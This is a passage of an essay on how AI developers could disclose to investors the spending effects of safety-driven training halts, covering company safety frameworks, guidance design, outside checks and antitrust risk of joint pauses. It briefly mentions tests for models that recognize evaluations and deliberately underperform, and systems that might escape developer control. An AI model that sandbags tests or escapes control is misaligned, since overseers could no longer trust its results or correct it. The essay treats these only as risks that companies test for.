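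Google's rules are looser on training. If a model could help people build weapons or mount cyberattacks, Google must reduce the risk before releasing it, but this requirement does not cover "internal deployment or further development". If a model greatly speeds up AI research, Google must also reduce the risk before using it internally in high-risk ways. Only the security condition applies to training, and Google can meet it by judging its existing security adequate. Google may also count a rival's release of a similar model with weak safeguards in favor of releasing its own, because its model would then add less danger. This version of the rules was still the newest in late September, according to *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026).

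A week later, on September 30, Google said that Gemini 4 Argon would go only to a vetted group of cybersecurity experts for now, so that hackers could not misuse it (eNCA, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). Four weeks after that, Alphabet left its capex forecast unchanged. As with OpenAI's shelved model, halting a release was compatible with a record building program.

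Amazon has promised only to withhold models, and has published no condition for stopping training. But it has stopped developing most of its Nova models for commercial reasons, to concentrate on a single larger one, according to The Next Web's *Amazon is winding down most of its Nova AI models to bet*. It raised its capex forecast the same year.

### Suleyman's promise

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, has gone further in interviews. In December 2025 he told Bloomberg that Microsoft would not continue to develop a system that might escape its control. AllMind filed its investor summary of the story, *Microsoft might wave the white flag on AI to protect humanity*, under "Corporate Guidance & Outlook", among other headings. A year later Suleyman told Axios that "if we can't align it we should not build it", as quoted in The News International's *Microsoft executives draw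 a red line on how much control AI should* (2026).

Suleyman's promise concerns loss of control, the risk for which Microsoft's written policy is least developed. The framework has listed this risk since February 2026 but sets no thresholds for it, and Microsoft is still working out how to test for it and how much of it to accept. Nobody outside the company can therefore say which test result would make Suleyman stop, and investors cannot estimate how likely he is to do so.

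### What investors hear about a halt

On Microsoft's July 2026 earnings call, Nadella said, "We are also accelerating our own model development," and listed more than a dozen new models. His opening remarks did not mention Microsoft's promise to pause development if it could not control a risk.

The risk factors in Microsoft's filings mainly describe how AI could harm the company. Its 2024 annual report warned that flawed AI systems could bring regulatory action, legal liability and damage to its reputation. That warning doesn't cover a decision by Microsoft itself to stop scaling AI. Alphabet's warning that "industry challenges" could leave it with excess capacity is broad enough to cover either a safety halt or a collapse in demand.

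No clear example has emerged of any of the four companies telling investors in 2026 that a safety halt might lower its capex. Such a warning could be buried in a long annual report, but it would do little to prepare investors if nobody noticed it. An analyst could find out more by asking Hood what would happen to the $170 billion if Microsoft used its pause clause.

### Naming the condition in advance

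A company could build a safety halt into its guidance. To use invented figures, it might forecast $200 billion of capex for the year, and add that it would spend $160 billion to $180 billion if its safety framework required it to stop training for more than six months. If it then halted, it would switch to a forecast it had already published.

Companies have issued guidance that allows for other risks. In April 2025 United Airlines gave two profit forecasts for the year: $11.50 to $13.50 a share if the economy stayed stable, and $7 to $9 if there was a recession. United's investors could see whether a recession had begun, but an AI company's investors cannot see a dangerous test result inside its laboratory, and a company that had lost customers might falsely claim to have found one.

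Suppose that in any year there is a 2 percent chance that real danger makes a company halt, and a 10 percent chance that weak demand does. A company with weak demand admits it four times out of five and blames safety the rest of the time. Investors should then expect a safety explanation to be true only half the time. If the company's guidance includes a safety condition, the excuse is easier to use, so suppose companies with weak demand use it two times out of five. The share of safety explanations that are true would then fall to a third.

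| Invented example | Genuine safety halts per year | False ones that investors believe possible | Chance that a safety explanation is true |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No condition in the guidance | 2% | 2% | 50% |
| Condition, nobody checks | 2% | 4% | 33% |
| Condition, outsiders expose nine in ten false claims | 2% | 0.4% | 83% |

On these assumptions, an unchecked condition makes the suspicion of weak demand worse. The assumption that companies would use the excuse more often may be wrong, but even without it, the condition alone would not help investors tell the two kinds of halt apart. It would, however, keep them from complaining that nobody had warned them, and it would strengthen the company's safe-harbor defense, since the company would have named the risk that occurred.

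Lawyers might soon make such a condition too vague to mean anything. "We may slow development for safety, regulatory, commercial or other reasons" could apply to any company in any year, so investors would learn nothing from it. There is some evidence that detail matters. In a 2016 study of risk factors in annual reports, Ole-Kristian Hope, Danqi Hu and Hai Lu measured how often companies used specific names, places and amounts. Share prices reacted more strongly to the more specific reports, and analysts were better able to assess the companies' risks. A useful condition would therefore name the type of danger, the test, the person who decides and the likely effect on spending.

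But a specific warning can alarm people. Todd Kravet and Volkan Muslu found in 2013 that when companies added sentences about risk to their annual reports, their shares became more volatile and traded more. An investor who reads a $20 billion to $40 billion estimate for a safety halt will want to know how likely a halt is, and the finance chief may have no good answer. A customer about to sign a five-year contract might ask for the right to leave if a halt disrupted the service.

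The customer's worry is easier to address. A training halt need not interrupt any model already in use, and the company could write that into both the contract and the forecast. Customers can already read the safety frameworks, so the condition would tell them little new apart from the amount of money.

The bigger difficulty is that if Microsoft were the first to give a separate forecast for a halt, investors might conclude that its models were more dangerous than its rivals', when it had only been more candid. They would have less reason to think so if all four companies gave one, or if a regulator required it.

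### Wider ranges and optional spending

A company could also give a wider range. Meta's January 2026 forecast of $115 billion to $135 billion was the widest given that year by any of the four companies in Fitzgerald's October tally. If Meta had been on course to spend the middle of that range, it could have stopped building for about a month and still finished inside it. To allow for a half-year halt, a company planning to spend $200 billion would need a range of $100 billion to $200 billion, which would be too wide to be useful to suppliers and analysts.

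A wide guidance range would not stop investors from reading a halt as a sign of weak demand either. Low spending would fall within the range, but investors still would not know the reason for it. The width of the range might even make them suspect from the start that management doubted customer demand.

Separating committed from optional spending would be more useful. In the earlier invented example, Alphabet plans to spend $280 billion in 2027, about $92 billion of it outside existing contracts. If Alphabet published that split, investors would know roughly how much it could cut without breaking a contract. But a company losing customers would also cut optional spending first, so the split would show only how large a halt could be, not whether a cut was made for safety. Publishing it might also weaken the company's bargaining position with suppliers, who would learn which orders it could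 not avoid.

Splitting the spending by purpose would do more to explain the reason for a cut. Suppose $30 billion of the optional spending was for research and $62 billion was for customers. If Alphabet cut only the $30 billion, it would look like a company that had stopped training. If it cut the $62 billion, people would reasonably ask whether it had lost customers. But a company could relabel the spending later, so an auditor would have to check the figures, as in Dean and Larsen's proposal.

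### Evidence that outsiders can check

The example above depends on outside checking. Google partly provides for this in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which has sections on tests by independent outsiders and on whether the model recognized tests and deliberately did badly on them. Suleyman also wants outsiders to see more. He told Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft AI chief*, that coordination among the leading laboratories would mean disclosing their models' capabilities to third parties.

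The companies mostly promise to publish evidence when they release a model, and in a halt they release nothing. Meta has committed to publishing a safety report for each new model it releases, and may publish one at other times if it thinks it appropriate. Amazon publishes its evaluations "in connection with the launch" of a model. If Google finds that a model poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, it aims to share information with government authorities, and may consider telling other outside organizations. Investors would most need public evidence about the models that companies withhold, but the companies have promised less of it for those models than for the ones they release.

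OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) shows what a fuller explanation might look like. In it, OpenAI tied the pace of its work to a security incident and to early evidence that its next model might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks. Anyone could later compare that explanation with what the company did.

Outside checks still have limits. The company usually chooses the testers and decides what they may see. A review of the current rules, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, criticizes Google for still relying on its own judgment, with little accountability to outsiders. Some evidence would be dangerous to publish, such as details of a weapon that a model had helped design. A government laboratory could examine that evidence in private and publicly confirm only that the danger was real.

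Even perfect evidence that a company's model was dangerous would not show investors that demand was still strong. The company would also need to show that customers were still waiting, for example by publishing how heavily it was using its machines and how much contracted work it had yet to deliver. With both kinds of evidence, it would have a good chance of convincing investors, but I would expect either kind alone to leave plenty of doubt.

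### What happened when airlines talked about capacity

If several companies announced a halt together, investors would have less reason to think any one of them was losing customers to the others. They might still suspect that demand had fallen across the whole industry, so a joint statement would need the same evidence as a statement from one company. Another reason to act together, according to Google, is that some safeguards do little for society unless every relevant developer adopts them.

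There is evidence that rivals can influence one another's capacity through earnings calls. *Coordinated Capacity Reduction and Public Communication in the Airline Industry* (2022), by Gaurab Aryal, Federico Ciliberto and Benjamin Leyden, uses transcripts of US airlines' earnings calls from 2002 to 2016 to identify when executives talked about "capacity discipline", an industry phrase for holding back the number of seats. It then matches the calls to the seats that each airline offered on each route.

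An executive's remark on a call applies to the whole company, but competitors differ from route to route. On some routes, every legacy carrier (an older, full-service airline such as Delta or United) had recently talked about capacity discipline, while on others at least one had not. The researchers could therefore compare routes flown by the same airline, which helps to rule out explanations such as a recession or a rise in its fuel costs.

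When all the legacy carriers on a route had talked about capacity discipline, they offered about 2 percent fewer seats there. On a route with 10,000 seats a month, that is about 200 seats, or little more than one flight. The reduction appeared only when the carriers talked about capacity discipline at the same time. If each airline had only been telling investors about its own plans, it should have cut seats whether or not its rivals had spoken.

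The study supports the view that public statements can help competitors hold back together, but a 2 percent cut is much smaller than a halt. Airlines could also expect fewer seats to raise fares, so each had a motive to join in. An AI developer that stopped training might lose its lead, and would want much better assurance that its rivals had stopped too.

### Why a joint halt is legally risky

The airlines' statements on their calls also led to lawsuits. In 2015, passengers sued American, Delta, Southwest and United, accusing them of conspiring to limit capacity. Southwest settled for $15 million and American for $45 million, without admitting wrongdoing. In 2023, a federal judge refused to dismiss the case against Delta and United before trial.

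Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually treat an agreement among competitors to limit output as illegal without asking whether it did any good. The agreement need not be written down, and a jury can infer it from public statements together with parallel conduct and other evidence. Rivals may lawfully watch one another and react, as long as they have not reached an understanding.

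An executive's offer to collude can lead to antitrust action even if no rival accepts it. On a 2004 earnings call, the chief executive of Valassis, which printed advertising inserts for newspapers, said his company would raise prices and leave its only rival's customers alone if the rival did the same. The Federal Trade Commission treated this as an invitation to collude, and Valassis settled in 2006. The agency brought a similar case against U-Haul, the truck-rental company, in 2010.

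The way an AI company announced a halt would therefore matter a great deal. "We have stopped training because our model failed this test" describes a decision the company made for its own reason. "We will cut next year's capex if Google and Amazon cut theirs" sounds very much like Valassis. Unfortunately, an executive who feared falling behind would want to say something closer to the second statement. An agreement to pause one dangerous kind of training might fare better in court than an agreement to build fewer data centers, because the companies would still compete for customers with all the capacity they had.

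A good motive may not protect companies from antitrust law if they agree to halt together. The National Society of Professional Engineers once barred its members from bidding against one another on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected that defense in 1978, holding that competitors could not justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself was unsafe.

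Informal encouragement from officials doesn't protect companies from antitrust liability. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that the government had known about and approved their program to buy up surplus gasoline. The Court held that officials could not grant an immunity Congress had not provided. A joint White House announcement of a halt would give AI companies some political cover, but a customer who later paid more for computing power could still sue.

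The Department of Justice can offer a little more certainty by telling companies in a business review letter whether it currently intends to challenge a plan, but the letter does not bind private plaintiffs. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act goes further by giving companies an antitrust defense for actions they take under a voluntary agreement that the government has sponsored and supervises. The Federal Emergency Management Agency set up such an agreement in 2020 so that competing suppliers could coordinate deliveries of medical equipment during the pandemic. Congress could write a similar defense for AI companies, but it would not protect them from competition authorities in Europe or elsewhere.

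The simplest arrangement would be a law or order requiring each developer to stop when its model failed a defined test. The companies would not need to agree on anything among themselves, and antitrust law generally leaves them free to lobby for such a rule together. Each could also use the rule as a condition in its guidance, with one forecast for a year without a required halt and another for a year with one. Investors could then check for themselves which forecast applied, as United's investors could with a recession.
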